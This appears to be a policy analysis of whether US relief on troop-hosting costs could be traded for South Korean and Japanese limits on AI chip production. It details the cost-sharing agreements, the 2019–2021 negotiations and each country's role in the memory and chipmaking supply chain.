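# Trading relief on US troop costs for limits on chip output in South Korea and Japan

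## How South Korea and Japan pay towards US troops, and where they stand in the AI chip supply chain

Japan and South Korea are US treaty allies that have hosted American troops for decades. About 55,000 are in Japan, the largest US force stationed abroad, and about 28,500 are in South Korea. These counts date from 2019 and 2020 and come from *Burden Sharing* (2021), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Special Measures Agreements (SMAs)* (2025) gives the same number for South Korea. Both host governments pay part of the cost of these forces, and Washington has repeatedly asked them to pay far more.

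The AI industry also depends on products from both countries. South Korean firms produce most of the memory that goes into AI chips, and Japanese firms supply many of the materials and machines that chip factories use. Some people who want to slow or control AI development have proposed international limits on chip production, which would probably not work unless South Korea and Japan took part.

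Under this trade, the United States would ease its demands that South Korea and Japan pay towards US troops, and the two countries would accept a limit on chip output in return.

### The default rule: Washington pays, the host provides land

The basic legal terms favor the host countries more than most of the public argument suggests. A status of forces agreement (SOFA) sets out the legal position of US forces in a country, including who pays for what. South Korea signed its agreement in 1966, and the text is in the U.S. Department of State's *Facilities and Areas and the Status of United States Armed Forces* (1967). Under Article V, the United States bears "all expenditures incident to the maintenance of the United States armed forces". South Korea provides the bases, the rights of way and its share of jointly used airfields and ports, and compensates landowners where appropriate. Article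 XXIV of Japan's agreement, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1960), has the same rule in almost the same words.

So, on a plain reading, the wages of local staff and the electricity bill are American costs. In South Korea, Washington did more than the rule required for a long time. It built most of the facilities that Seoul was supposed to provide but could not afford, according to the *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense.

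Japan began paying more than it was obliged to before South Korea did. It started in 1978 with voluntary contributions that people in Japan still call the "sympathy budget", according to Japan Press Weekly's *Japan’s payment for US military-related expenses exceeds 1 trillion yen* (2026). In 1987, Japan and the United States brought part of these payments under a treaty, the first Special Measures Agreement (SMA), a fixed-term agreement under which the host takes over costs that the SOFA leaves with the United States. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Japan has since 1987 borne part of the costs that the United States "is obliged to bear".

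South Korea followed Japan in 1991, when it began paying towards the cost of US troops under a Special Measures Agreement (SMA). The Congressional Research Service traces the change to US budget deficits in the late 1980s, when South Korea was becoming a middle-income country and some members of Congress thought it could pay more. The two countries have signed twelve SMAs since 1991.

The SOFA stays in force when an SMA expires, so if nothing replaces the SMA, the default rule applies again and Washington pays the bill. The host country is therefore under no legal pressure to sign a new SMA, and any American pressure has to come from outside the agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration could use troop withdrawals and tariffs as leverage if it wanted to change the current Korean agreement.

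### What each agreement pays for

South Korea pays for labour, logistics and construction. Negotiators first settle one total for the year and then divide it. According to South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, the total in 2019 was 1.0389 trillion won, of which 48 per cent went on the salaries of Koreans who work for United States Forces Korea (USFK), 36 per cent on construction such as barracks, and 16 per cent on logistics, which includes storing munitions, maintaining aircraft and moving equipment by rail and road. The ministry's figures also show that the annual payment rose from $150 million in 1991, the first year, to $620 million in 2004. The dollar amount fell only once in that period, from $390 million in 1998 to $330 million in 1999. After 2004, Seoul switched to paying in won, and the agreed sum did not fall between 2005 and 2019, so a cut would be unusual, though possible.

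The November 2024 agreement sets South Korea's payment towards US troops for 2026 at 1.5192 trillion won (The Asia Business Daily, *2026 South Korea-US Military Defense Cost Sharing Agreement Reached*, 2024). The Congressional Research Service puts this at roughly $1.19 billion.

Japan's agreement works differently. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement between Japan and the United States of America*, which the two governments signed in January 2022, contains no total at all. It lists kinds of expense, and for each of them Japan bears "all or a part". They are:

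- wages and allowances of the Japanese staff who work for the US forces, down to cold-area allowances and the special pay of tanker crews;
- electricity, gas, water and sewerage, and fuel for heating, cooking and hot water;
- equipment, materials and services for training on the bases, which the US government buys and Japan pays for;
- the extra cost of moving US exercises to another place, when Japan has asked for the move.

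Japan decides each year how much it will pay in each cost category and notifies Washington. The two governments also set caps and percentages in side arrangements. According to GAO, Japan paid for no more than 23,178 workers under the 2016 agreement, and the United States paid for about 3,000 more. The terms sometimes move in the host's favour. Japan's share of the utility bill fell from 72 per cent under the previous agreement to 61 per cent under the 2016 one.

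Japan's current agreement with the US runs until 31 March 2027. Japan now pays about 211 billion yen ($1.3 billion) a year, according to *Japonya, ülkede konuşlu ABD güçleri için yıllık katkı payını yükseltmeyi planlıyor*, a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı of reporting in the Japanese newspaper Asahi. The two countries are negotiating a successor, and the US is asking for about three times as much.

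South Korea pays more per American soldier than Japan does, roughly $42,000 a year compared with $24,000. These figures cover only regular payments, which are the smaller part of Japan's contribution.

### Most of the money never leaves the host country

Seoul and Tokyo send very little of their host-nation support to the Pentagon as cash. In South Korea, all of the labour money goes to Korean employees, while all of the logistics support and 88 per cent of the construction come in kind through Korean contractors, according to a white paper from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense. The remaining 12 per cent of the construction money pays for design and oversight. Based on those shares, about 96 per cent of the 2019 payment stayed in the Korean economy. The ministry has an incentive to stress this because it must defend the payments before parliament, but USFK gave much the same account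 in 2014, saying that most of the funding recirculates through Korean wages, supply contracts and building work.

Most of Japan's payments also stay in the country. According to GAO, Japan paid $5.3 billion under its SMAs from 2016 to 2019, of which $4.3 billion was wages for Japanese workers and about $820 million offset utility bills. Only the $184 million for relocating training exercises could have included much spending abroad. Japan began paying for training equipment in 2022, which may have sent slightly more money abroad, since the US government buys the equipment and can choose American firms.

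A billion dollars of relief on troop costs could be worth rather less to Seoul than a billion dollars of ordinary revenue. If Washington accepts a smaller payment and pays the Korean cleaners and electricians itself, the Korean treasury gains and nobody in Korea loses. Otherwise, part of the saving comes from the incomes of Korean workers and builders, who will complain to the government.

### What the forces cost altogether

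The best official estimate of the total cost is still GAO's, which covers 2016 to 2019. The US figures are obligations, meaning money that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps legally committed to spend. All amounts are four-year totals in billions of dollars.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| US spending on its forces there | 20.9 | 13.4 |
| Host's payments under SMAs | 5.3 | 3.3 |
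| Host's other direct support | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Host's direct support in total | 12.6 | 5.8 |

The rows on other direct support mostly cover spending on moving bases. Japan spent $5.4 billion on a long programme to relocate and reduce US forces, much of it in Okinawa, the southern island where most of them are based. That included $2.1 billion of construction to replace the Marine air station at Futenma and $1 billion in cash towards moving Marines to Guam. South Korea spent $2.5 billion on new facilities for the troops who moved from Yongsan, a garrison in central Seoul, to Camp Humphreys, about forty miles south.

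The hosts' share of the cost depends on what is counted, and each side has a version it prefers. Japan paid about 38 per cent of combined American and host spending, and South Korea about 30 per cent. If only SMA money is counted, both shares fall to around a fifth. However, $11.5 billion of the US spending in Japan went on military pay and related personnel costs, most of which Washington would owe wherever the troops lived. Without that, the United States spent $9.4 billion, less than Japan's $12.6 billion. An American negotiator would reply that much of the Japanese money bought things Japan wanted, such as fewer Marines in Okinawa, and that Seoul asked for the Yongsan move. That is a fair point, and one reason the two sides argue over the SMA figure instead.

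Based on the table, the entire American presence in South Korea cost about $4.8 billion a year, counting both governments' contributions. In 2019 Washington asked Seoul alone for $5 billion, more than that total.

GAO's total is a minimum because it leaves out the cost of units that rotate through the two countries for limited periods, as well as spending by bodies such as the Defense Logistics Agency. *The True Cost of the U.S. Military in South Korea*, an outside attempt at a fuller count by the Center for International Policy, treats the GAO study as one of the best sources available but concludes that nobody can calculate a complete figure from the data the Pentagon keeps.

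The figures for host support also leave things out. Both governments forgo rent on the land and waive taxes, tolls and duties, and South Korea lends the US Army some of its soldiers. The Pentagon does not estimate the value of any of this. One of its officials told GAO that waived taxes should not count, because the SOFAs already require the waivers. Japan also spent $947 million over the four years on subsidies to the towns around the bases, which American officials regard as a self-imposed cost.

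On the widest Japanese count, the state budgeted 1.2 trillion yen in connection with US forces in fiscal 2025, Japan Press Weekly reports. This is nearly six times the regular annual payment. The count comes from Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, which has long opposed the bases and includes everything it can, but the Defense Ministry supplied the numbers at Akahata's request.

These accounts leave out what the United States gains from the arrangement. All nine outside experts GAO interviewed agreed that the troops strengthen both alliances. Officials at the American embassies said the troops let Washington project power across the region and deter China, Russia and North Korea. If that is right, the payments are not simply a fee for protection, and carrying out a threat to withdraw the troops would hurt the United States too.

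### Host-nation support, defence budgets and arms purchases

Washington has asked its allies for money in several ways, which are easy to confuse because they are all called burden-sharing. Host-nation support pays for American forces. Defence spending targets, set as a share of GDP, concern the ally's own armed forces. Arms purchases send money out of the ally's country when the seller is American.

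South Korea's payment for US troops is small compared with its defence budget. Parliament set the 2027 budget at 72.6 trillion won, up 7.3 per cent, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026). The troop payment is about 2 per cent of that, and the budget's one-year increase of close to 5 trillion won is more than three times the payment. Much of the new money is for a purpose that Washington might well welcome. The budget includes 11.9 trillion won for self-reliant defence and the transfer of wartime operational control, after which a South Korean rather than an American general would command the combined forces in a war.

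Arms purchases mostly sit inside the defence budget and are far larger than the sums in dispute over US troops. When the South Korean parliament reviewed the ministry's proposal, it cut a net 621.8 billion won, mainly because the won had risen against the dollar and made foreign weapons cheaper. The cut drew little attention, although it equalled about a third of what Seoul pays for USFK in a year.

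Japan shows why the distinction between defence spending and host-nation support matters. Defense News' *Japan's 2026 defense white paper highlights new era of crisis* (2026) reports that Tokyo has already reached 2 per cent of GDP on defence and wants a record 8.9 trillion yen. Its stated aim is to be able, by fiscal 2027, to take the main responsibility for repelling an invasion. Even so, in November 2026 Washington was demanding more than 3 trillion yen over five years for hosting US troops, according to Japan Today's *U.S. demands Japan triple troop-hosting costs to ¥3 tril over 5 years*. Because an ally that meets one demand can still face another, a promise of relief would be worth very little unless it named exactly which demand it covered.

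### Memory from South Korea, materials and machines from Japan

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of calculations in parallel, packaged with its own memory. The memory is at least as much of a bottleneck as the processor. DRAM is the working memory of any computer, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers that are connected vertically. HBM sits right beside the processor so that data can move between them very fast. Without it, an AI processor would be idle much of the time.

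Two South Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make most of the world's DRAM and HBM. Their main rival is the American company Micron. South Korea therefore has unusually direct influence over the number of AI chips, because fewer stacks of HBM means fewer finished chips, however many processors other countries can make.

It also makes chips a national priority for Seoul in a way that troop payments are not. The 2027 budget deal sets up a Future Fund to hold excess tax revenue from the semiconductor industry, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). In the same budget, parliament added 192.6 billion won to relocate the military airport at Gwangju, in the south-west, more quickly, because the government wants the site for a large semiconductor cluster. An air force fighter wing will move to three other bases in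 the meantime, The Korea Herald reports.

Japan is further up the supply chain. Some memory chips are made in Japan, but the country matters mainly as a supplier to chip factories elsewhere. Japanese firms are leading suppliers of silicon wafers, the discs on which chips are made, and of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to transfer the circuit pattern to the wafer. Other Japanese firms, such as Tokyo Electron, build machines that coat, etch and clean the wafers.

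A limit on chip output would work differently in the two countries. In South Korea it could be a ceiling on units of memory. In Japan it would have to be a ceiling on chipmaking inputs, and how soon it took effect would depend on which inputs it covered. Factories use up photoresist and wafers continuously, so a cut in supply would reduce output within months, once stocks ran down. Machines last for years, so restricting their sale would slow the building of new factories but leave existing ones running.

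South Korea's output is also difficult to limit because HBM starts out as DRAM, and the same factories can serve AI data centres, laptops and cars. If a limit covered only HBM, the factories could later switch back to making it. A limit on all DRAM would be much harder to get around, but it would also raise the price of nearly every electronic device.

South Korea and Japan could not limit AI chip output alone. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands pays nearly as much towards US troops, so something other than relief on troop costs would have to bring them into an agreement.

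### What a limit on production would involve

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ in how much they would require of chip manufacturers. The mildest version would track chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 under which monitors would follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre. A stricter version would cap how many chips may be made. Another option is to halt production at any factory, or fab, that inspectors cannot monitor.

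Tracking would mean paperwork, inspectors and some worry about trade secrets for Samsung or SK Hynix, but they could go on selling as many chips as they like. The threat to halt unmonitored fabs is mostly there to get companies to let the inspectors in. Only a cap would reduce the sales of a company that cooperates fully. Seoul and Tokyo might plausibly agree to tracking for modest compensation, or perhaps even for the sake of good relations. They would want serious compensation for a cap, which makes it harder to obtain in exchange for relief on troop costs.

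Washington could offer relief by accepting a lower payment than the host makes now, dropping a demand for a higher one, or promising not to reopen a payment already agreed. Dropping a demand would not reduce what the US Treasury currently receives. South Korea's payment is fixed to the end of 2030, so a promise not to reopen it would be the most useful form of relief for Seoul. Japan's agreement is about to expire, so Tokyo needs Washington to reduce its new demand.

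Nobody appears to have proposed this trade in public in South Korea, Japan or Washington. People who write about chip limits tend to focus on arms control and inspection, while people who write about host-nation support usually focus on budgets and bases, so the two groups may not have talked to each other. Another possible reason is that the relief on troop costs looks too small for the trade to work. The South Korean government proposed a Future Fund of 162.3 trillion won, more than a hundred times what it pays towards American troops in a year.

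## South Korea, 2019 to 2021: the demand for five billion dollars

### The one-year deal of early 2019

South Korea's ninth SMA expired at the end of 2018, and Donald Trump wanted far more money from the next one. During his 2016 campaign he had threatened to pull the troops out unless Seoul paid all of their costs. As president he first asked for less, a 50 per cent rise according to Defense One's *Esper, Milley Push South Korea to Pay More for US Troop Protection* (2019), or double according to other accounts. The news agency UPI reported that by late December 2018 the American ambassador had lowered the request to $1 billion for a single year.

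In early 2019 Seoul agreed to pay 1.0389 trillion won (about $925 million), 8.2 per cent more than in 2018 and slightly above the 1 trillion won it had said it would not exceed. Trump later boasted of an extra $500 million a year, but the real increase was about $70 million. *Trump’s False Claim About Defense ‘Deal’ with South Korea* (2023), an article by the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, rejects his claim.

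Seoul's most damaging concession was probably the length of the deal. The ninth agreement had run for five years, but this one ran for one, so Washington could make a new demand within months.

### Where the figure came from

John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, writes in his memoir that Trump told President Moon Jae-in at a White House lunch on 11 April 2019 that the United States spent $5 billion a year on its bases in South Korea. Bolton also writes that in July, after he had visited Seoul and Tokyo, Trump told him the way to get $5 billion from South Korea and $8 billion from Japan was to threaten to withdraw all the troops. Baek summarises these passages in *Trump, "North Korea's Missile is a Positive Factor for Defense Cost Increase"*. Bolton had fallen out with Trump by the time he published the memoir, but the Korean figure matches what American negotiators asked for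 in autumn 2019.

Officials at the State Department and the Pentagon talked Trump down to $4.7 billion and then had to justify the figure. A congressional aide told CNN that this was "a backwards process", in which officials started from the president's number and looked for costs to match it. KVIA's *Trump hikes price tag for US forces in Korea almost 400%*, which carries the CNN report, lists some of these costs. Seoul might pay for "readiness", joint exercises, troops and equipment that rotate through the country, and some of the personnel costs of the Americans stationed there. If bombers flew past as a show of force, the aide said, Washington would bill Seoul for the trip. Snyder's *U.S.-South Korea Tensions* adds operations and equipment outside South Korea that are related to its defence. The existing agreement covered only labour, logistics and construction.

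The $4.7 billion demand was just over five times the 2019 payment. Some reports called it a fivefold demand and others a 400 per cent increase, which is the same amount.

*Trump wants South Korea and Japan to pay more for defense* (Allen, Flynn and Martinez-Machain, 2019) cites a Pentagon estimate that the US presence in South Korea would cost $4.5 billion in fiscal 2020. Trump's demand for $5 billion was therefore close to the full cost, including the wages of American soldiers. Several Korea experts thought he had made the figure up, but that may be slightly unfair.

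The administration's public case supported a much smaller number. In January 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Secretary of Defence Mark Esper argued in *South Korea Is an Ally, Not a Dependent* that Seoul bore "no more than one-third" of the costs most directly tied to stationing the troops. Three times Seoul's payment is a little under $3 billion, a total that The National Interest's *Why America Needs to Conclude Alliance Cost Talks With South Korea Now* also draws from their article. That is about $2 billion less than the demand. To justify the rest, the two secretaries pointed to advanced American capabilities based outside South Korea and wrote that the SMA should cover more of the cost of defending the country.

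### The talks break down

Formal talks began in September 2019. On 19 November the chief American negotiator, James DeHart, ended a session in Seoul early and said he was giving the Koreans "some time to reconsider". Stars and Stripes' *US and South Korea cut short defense cost-sharing talks* calls the episode a rare public display of discord. South Korea's Foreign Ministry said the Americans wanted a drastic increase "by establishing a new article", while Seoul would only discuss an increase within the existing framework.

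Reuters later reported another reason for the walkout (Malay Mail, 2020). A source familiar with the talks said the Koreans had offered that day to pay less than before, which offended the American team. A South Korean official denied this.

Seoul objected to a new article for reasons beyond the size of the bill. The two governments had haggled over totals for decades, and a high total can come down in a later round. A new category of cost would have been harder to remove, and it would have made Seoul pay for forces it does not host. The one-year agreement had lapsed by the time the negotiators met again in January 2020. The Korean side repeated at that meeting that any deal had to stay within the SMA, The Korea Times (2020) reported.

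### Seoul offers 13 per cent

The two teams met in Los Angeles in mid-March 2020, despite pandemic travel restrictions. Trump and Moon spoke by phone on 24 March, after which the gap between the two sides narrowed quickly. On 31 March the Korean negotiator, Jeong Eun-bo, said the talks were in their final stage. The tentative deal was for a 13 per cent rise and a five-year term, according to Lim's *US-ROK Defense Cost-Sharing 'Provisional Agreement' Officially Rejected by Trump*.

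Trump turned down Seoul's offer of a 13 per cent increase around the start of April, after consulting Esper and Pompeo. The office of Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, published an article, *Burden-sharing talks are distracting Washington and Seoul from the North Korean threat*, saying that the two secretaries had already reached agreement with their Korean counterparts. The article also calls the offer the largest in the history of the alliance. That is wrong, since the 2002 agreement brought a rise of 25.7 per cent, but Seoul had never offered more money. On 20 April Trump confirmed the refusal at a White House briefing.

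On 7 May a senior American official said the US now wanted $1.3 billion, or about 1.59 trillion won, roughly 50 per cent more than the 2019 payment. Baek's *US, "South Korea Must Pay $1.3 Billion in Defense Cost Sharing"* reported that the official called this "quite reasonable" compared with $5 billion and said it was the final offer. Seoul said 13 per cent was its own final offer.

Within about six months, Washington had dropped more than $3 billion of its demand without getting anything in return. The two final offers differed by around 420 billion won ($340 million) a year. That gap is a much better guide to the value of relief than the opening demand. Seoul never expected to pay $5 billion, which one of its officials called "a non-starter in the first place", so it would hardly have given up something valuable to get that demand withdrawn.

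### The furlough

Washington's most concrete means of pressure was the threat to stop paying Korean workers on its bases. On 1 October 2019, three months before the agreement lapsed, U.S. Forces Korea (USFK) warned its Korean employees' union that they might be put on unpaid leave. On 28 January 2020, it began sending individual notices of potential furlough to its nearly 9,000 Korean workers (USFK, *USFK Issues 60-Day Notice of Potential Furlough to KN Employees*, 2020). The command said it would soon run out of money for their wages without Korean funding.

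About 4,000 of the workers went on unpaid leave on 1 April. Abraham Denmark, a former Pentagon official, told Reuters that nothing of the kind had happened since the alliance began in 1953. The American commander, General Robert Abrams, called the furloughs "heartbreaking". Esper let him keep the workers needed for health, safety and minimum readiness. The pandemic had already slowed activity on the bases. The government had also banned demonstrations because of it, so the union put one protester at a time outside the bases and the US embassy.

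The furloughs put pressure on Seoul by hurting workers it wanted to protect, but they also hurt the American forces that employed them. Seoul had asked to settle the workers' wages separately, before the main agreement, but Washington had refused because it wanted a comprehensive deal. The South Korean parliament then passed a special law to support the workers.

In June the Pentagon gave way and accepted a Korean proposal under which Seoul was to pay over $200 million to fund the entire Korean workforce until the end of 2020. All the furloughed workers were to return by mid-June. The Asia Business Daily attributed the change to American worries that a long furlough would weaken the combined defence, and to the new Korean law, which had already partly reduced the furlough's impact.

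The Department of Defense release announcing the arrangement shows that the United States was under pressure. It states that the United States had "unilaterally shouldered the burden" of all costs since the agreement lapsed. Even after June, the United States would keep paying for all the logistics contracts, and important construction projects would stay suspended. The SOFA assigned these costs to the United States by default. With the wages settled, Seoul had no urgent reason to raise its offer.

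### What Congress did

Trump also threatened to withdraw troops, which Congress had made harder. Snyder notes that the defence authorisation act for 2019 barred cutting the force in South Korea below 22,000. The act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019, raised that floor to 28,500, the number already there. The secretary of defence could still allow a cut below the new floor by certifying that it served national security. The same act ordered the GAO study of what the troops in Japan and South Korea cost.

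Members of both parties disliked the demand. The House Armed Services Committee held a hearing, *Security Update on the Korean Peninsula* (2020), on 28 January 2020, the day USFK began sending out its notices. Adam Smith, the committee's Democratic chairman, asked the Pentagon to explain the policy behind such a large request. "We are not just there to protect South Korea," he said. The South Korean ambassador had told him that Washington had asked for $5 billion, that Seoul was willing to give $1 billion, and that the two would work it out. John Rood, the Pentagon's policy chief, shared the worry about straining the alliance and said the Koreans were "no pushovers".

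None of this stopped Trump from asking for money, but it meant Seoul could treat a full withdrawal as unlikely. The Pentagon denied a November 2019 news report that Washington was considering removing up to 4,000 troops.

### What South Koreans were willing to pay

Most South Koreans liked the alliance but did not want to pay more for it. In a poll that the government-funded Korea Institute for National Unification published in November 2019, 96 per cent opposed any increase in Seoul's share of the cost. About three quarters wanted to keep the payment as it was and a quarter wanted to cut it, though 91 per cent of respondents thought the American troops were necessary (Gallo 2019, *Poll*, Voice of America).

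A month later the answers looked softer. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *While Positive toward US Alliance, South Koreans Want to Counter Trump's Demands* reports a telephone survey of 1,000 adults on 9–11 December 2019, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Asked how Seoul should respond to the request for $4.7 billion, 68 per cent said it should negotiate a lower cost and 26 per cent said it should refuse to pay. Among those who wanted to negotiate, 60 per cent wanted a figure below 2 trillion won and 30 per cent wanted one between 2 and 3 trillion.

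That last group is about a fifth of all respondents, and they were apparently willing to accept a payment two to nearly three times as large. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 per cent who opposed any increase, but the wording probably explains most of the difference. Respondents in one poll were asked about raising the payment at all, while those in the other were first given the figure of $4.7 billion, which makes 2 trillion won look modest. Trump's demand may have had some of the same effect on the negotiators.

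In the December survey, 54 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the alliance but with fewer American troops if the talks failed, while 33 per cent wanted the force to stay as it was. Most expected failure to harm national security, but they do not seem to have been worried enough to pay whatever Washington asked. Seventy-four per cent opposed paying for US forces stationed elsewhere in the Pacific, which was close to what the new cost items involved.

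The furlough did little to change opinion of the alliance. Friedhoff (2020), in *Troop Withdrawal Likely to Undermine South Korean Public Support for Alliance*, reports a second Chicago Council survey of 1,000 adults, conducted on 23–25 June 2020. Support for the alliance was 90 per cent, down from 92 per cent in December, and support for the long-term stationing of US troops was unchanged at 74 per cent. Friedhoff thought an actual withdrawal would do far more damage than an argument about money, because support depended on people believing that the United States would defend them.

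### The settlement of March 2021

Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021. The negotiators met in Washington from 5 to 7 March and finished the eleventh SMA there. It covered six years, from 2020 to 2025. Yoo, in *South Korea and the U.S. Reach Final Agreement on Defense Cost-Sharing Pact*, sets out the terms:

- For 2020 the total stayed at the 2019 level of 1.0389 trillion won. The governments subtracted 314.4 billion won that Seoul had already spent on the base workers, which left 724.5 billion to pay.
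- For 2021 Seoul would pay 1.1833 trillion won, a rise of 13.9 per cent.
- From 2022 to 2025 the payment would rise each year by the same percentage as South Korea's defence budget had risen the year before.
- At least 85 per cent of the Korean workers' wages had to come out of the Korean payment, and Washington would try to make it 87. The old minimum was 75. If a future agreement lapsed, Seoul could go on paying wages at the previous year's level.

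The wage clauses were meant to prevent another furlough, so the agreement took away the pressure Washington had used in 2020. The South Korean parliament approved the deal on 31 August 2021, and it took effect the next day.

| Date | Whose figure | Annual payment | Compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | Agreed | 1.0389 trillion won | – |
| Autumn 2019 | Washington's demand | $4.7–5 billion | about 5 times |
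| March 2020 | Seoul's offer | about 1.17 trillion won | up 13% |
| May 2020 | Washington's "final offer" | $1.3 billion (about 1.59 trillion won) | up about 50% |
| March 2021 | Agreed for 2021 | 1.1833 trillion won | up 13.9% |

The increase agreed for 2021 was less than one percentage point above the 13 per cent Trump had refused, and it started a year later. If the refused increase would have applied from 2020, as seems likely, refusing it cost the United States about 135 billion won that year. The United States gained at most 9 billion won from the refusal in 2021. A full comparison would need the yearly increases in the refused deal, which neither government appears to have published.

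### Did Seoul simply wait for a new president?

The timing strongly suggests that Seoul waited for Trump to leave office. It called a 13 per cent increase its final offer in May 2020, did not improve it for the rest of his term, and signed for almost the same figure within weeks of his departure. Officials and reporters had warned in April 2020 that the talks might drift to the November election.

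But Seoul seems to have tried to settle with Trump first, failed because he overruled his own officials, and only then found that it could wait. In March 2020 it offered more money than ever before, and its negotiator publicly expected to sign. A government that planned to run down the clock would have had no reason to do that. By the time Seoul was waiting, Washington was paying most of the bills, Congress had made a withdrawal difficult, the base workers were back on the payroll, and the election was only months away. Waiting would have been much riskier with three years of the term left.

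Another weakness of waiting is that the same president can return to office. AsiaOne's *How has the US-South Korea relationship evolved under Trump?* (2026) notes that Trump still argues that South Korea pays too little, despite an agreement that runs to 2030.

The episode suggests that in a deal involving chips, Seoul would give less weight to any demand tied to one president. It would compare what it had to give up for relief with what it would lose by holding out until the next election, and in 2020 it stood to lose little by holding out.

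### Did the demand change what counted as reasonable?

Some South Koreans thought that Trump had won after all. The 13.9 per cent increase was the largest in nearly two decades and well above the average of about 8.5 per cent between SMAs. A month earlier, Japan had agreed to a rise of only 1.2 per cent, although for a single year. The newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun pointed out that this was the first agreement to link the payment to the defence budget. It predicted that Seoul would be paying nearly 1.5 trillion won by 2025, and so would end up giving Trump what he had asked for.

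The shift was smaller than the 13.9 per cent rise suggests. The Foreign Ministry explained the figure as the sum of 7.4 per cent, the growth of the 2020 defence budget, and 6.5 per cent for the larger share of Korean wages. Seoul had reason to want the second part, which went to Korean workers and protected them from another furlough. The payment had also stayed flat in 2020, so the increase averages 6.7 per cent a year over two years, less than the increase Seoul had accepted in 2019.

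The link to the defence budget is better evidence that the demand had a lasting effect. Under the previous five-year agreement, from 2014 to 2018, the payment rose by about 1 per cent a year, according to figures from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense. Between 2021 and 2025 it rose by more than 4 per cent a year. The Asia Business Daily put the 2025 payment at 1.4028 trillion won, which was 35 per cent above 2019 and somewhat below Kyunghyang's forecast. The payment for 2026 is 46 per cent above 2019, close to the 50 per cent rise that Trump wanted in May 2020, but it comes six years later and inflation has reduced the won's value.

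If Seoul had granted an average increase of 8.5 per cent in 2020 and then 1 per cent a year, it would have paid roughly 1.18 trillion won in 2025, about 220 billion won less than it did. The difference is about $160 million a year, or around 4 per cent of the increase Trump originally demanded. This probably overstates what he achieved, because prices rose faster after 2021 and any agreement might have allowed for that.

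The United States did not get the five billion dollars it demanded, but the demand raised South Korea's payment slightly. Both explanations have some merit, though the second involves little money.

### What Seoul offered besides money

Seoul tried several times to get credit for contributions other than its payments towards US troop costs. At the lunch in April 2019, Moon answered Trump's complaint about the bases by saying that many Korean companies were investing in the United States and that South Korea spent 2.4 per cent of its GDP on defence. During the pandemic, his government said it would make test kits available to the United States and help test American troops.

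South Korea had bought $13 billion of American weapons over four years, or more than $3 billion a year, according to Brookings' *Trump shakedowns are threatening two key U.S. alliances in Asia*. The country had also paid 92 per cent of the $11 billion cost of Camp Humphreys. Pompeo and Esper acknowledged South Korea's modernised fighter aircraft, its rising defence budget and its deployments in support of US-led coalitions in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Persian Gulf. They wrote that the United States was "grateful for these contributions" but still asked for more money.

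There is no sign that any of this reduced South Korea's payment. Yoo and Lee, in *Korea and the US Gain Practical Benefits with Defense Cost-Sharing Agreement*, describe the 2021 bargain as an exchange within the SMA, in which Seoul got a first-year freeze and a long term and Washington got a double-digit increase. Moon's remark about corporate investment came closest to an economic offer, but he seems to have meant it as a reply to Trump rather than as half of a trade. The agreement did link the payment to South Korea's defence budget, but this worked against Seoul, because faster growth in spending on its own forces meant faster growth in its payment for the American ones.

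## South Korea's 2024 agreement and the US attempt to reopen it in 2025

South Korea and the United States agreed on a successor to the eleventh SMA in October 2024, when the existing agreement still had more than a year to run. Donald Trump was running for president again. Seoul had held out against him in 2020, and now it had a chance to settle how much it would pay before he could return to office.

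### The terms

The twelfth SMA covers 2026 to 2030. Seoul pays 1.5192 trillion won in 2026, 8.3 per cent more than the 1.4028 trillion it paid in 2025. After that the payment rises each year with consumer prices, by at most 5 per cent, according to South Korean foreign ministry terms reported by The Asia Business Daily. Each rise is based on the inflation rate of two years earlier.

If the payment rose by the full 5 per cent in each of the four years after 2026, Seoul would pay about 1.85 trillion won in 2030 (1.5192 trillion × 1.05⁴). That is $1.3 billion at 1,400 won to the dollar, roughly the rate when the agreement took effect. If inflation were around 2 per cent, as the ministry expected, the 2030 payment would be about 1.64 trillion won. Seoul cannot owe more than about 8.4 trillion won, or $6 billion, over the five years.

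The link to prices may matter more to Seoul than the ceiling, because South Korea can now spend more on its own forces without automatically paying more for American ones. Under the eleventh SMA, the payment grew as fast as South Korea's defence budget, which parliament has just raised by 7.3 per cent for 2027. Four annual rises of that size would have taken the payment to just over 2 trillion won in 2030, about 370 billion more than under the 2024 agreement with inflation at 2 per cent.

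Under the new agreement, Seoul also stopped paying to maintain American equipment based outside the Korean peninsula. The sums were probably small, but the change was the opposite of what Washington had wanted in 2019, when it asked Seoul to pay for more of the US forces based elsewhere.

In return, Washington got the 8.3 per cent rise in the first year. This is almost exactly the average increase from one SMA to the next, so Seoul does not seem to have paid extra for signing early.

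### Signed the day before the election

The two teams held eight rounds of talks in 2024, in Washington, Seoul and Hawaii, according to Stars and Stripes reporter Choi. They finished unusually early. ABC News' *The US and South Korea reach new deal on costs* reported that the Biden administration had pushed to complete the agreement before the November election, partly to calm South Korean fears about what Trump might demand. The two governments signed on 4 November 2024, the day before Americans voted. NK News' *US, ROK sign defense deal aimed at Trump-proofing alliance, day before election* (2024) stated the apparent motive in its headline.

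In a Chicago interview in mid-October, Trump called South Korea a "money machine" and said it would be paying $10 billion a year for US troops if he were president, according to The Korea Daily's *Trump claims ‘money machine’ South Korea would pay $10 billion a year*. South Korea's foreign ministry responded that the 2024 agreement was reasonable. The ministry also wanted it in force before the end of the year to provide legal stability, The Asia Business Daily's *Trump Mentions '10 Billion Dollar Defense Cost'* reported.

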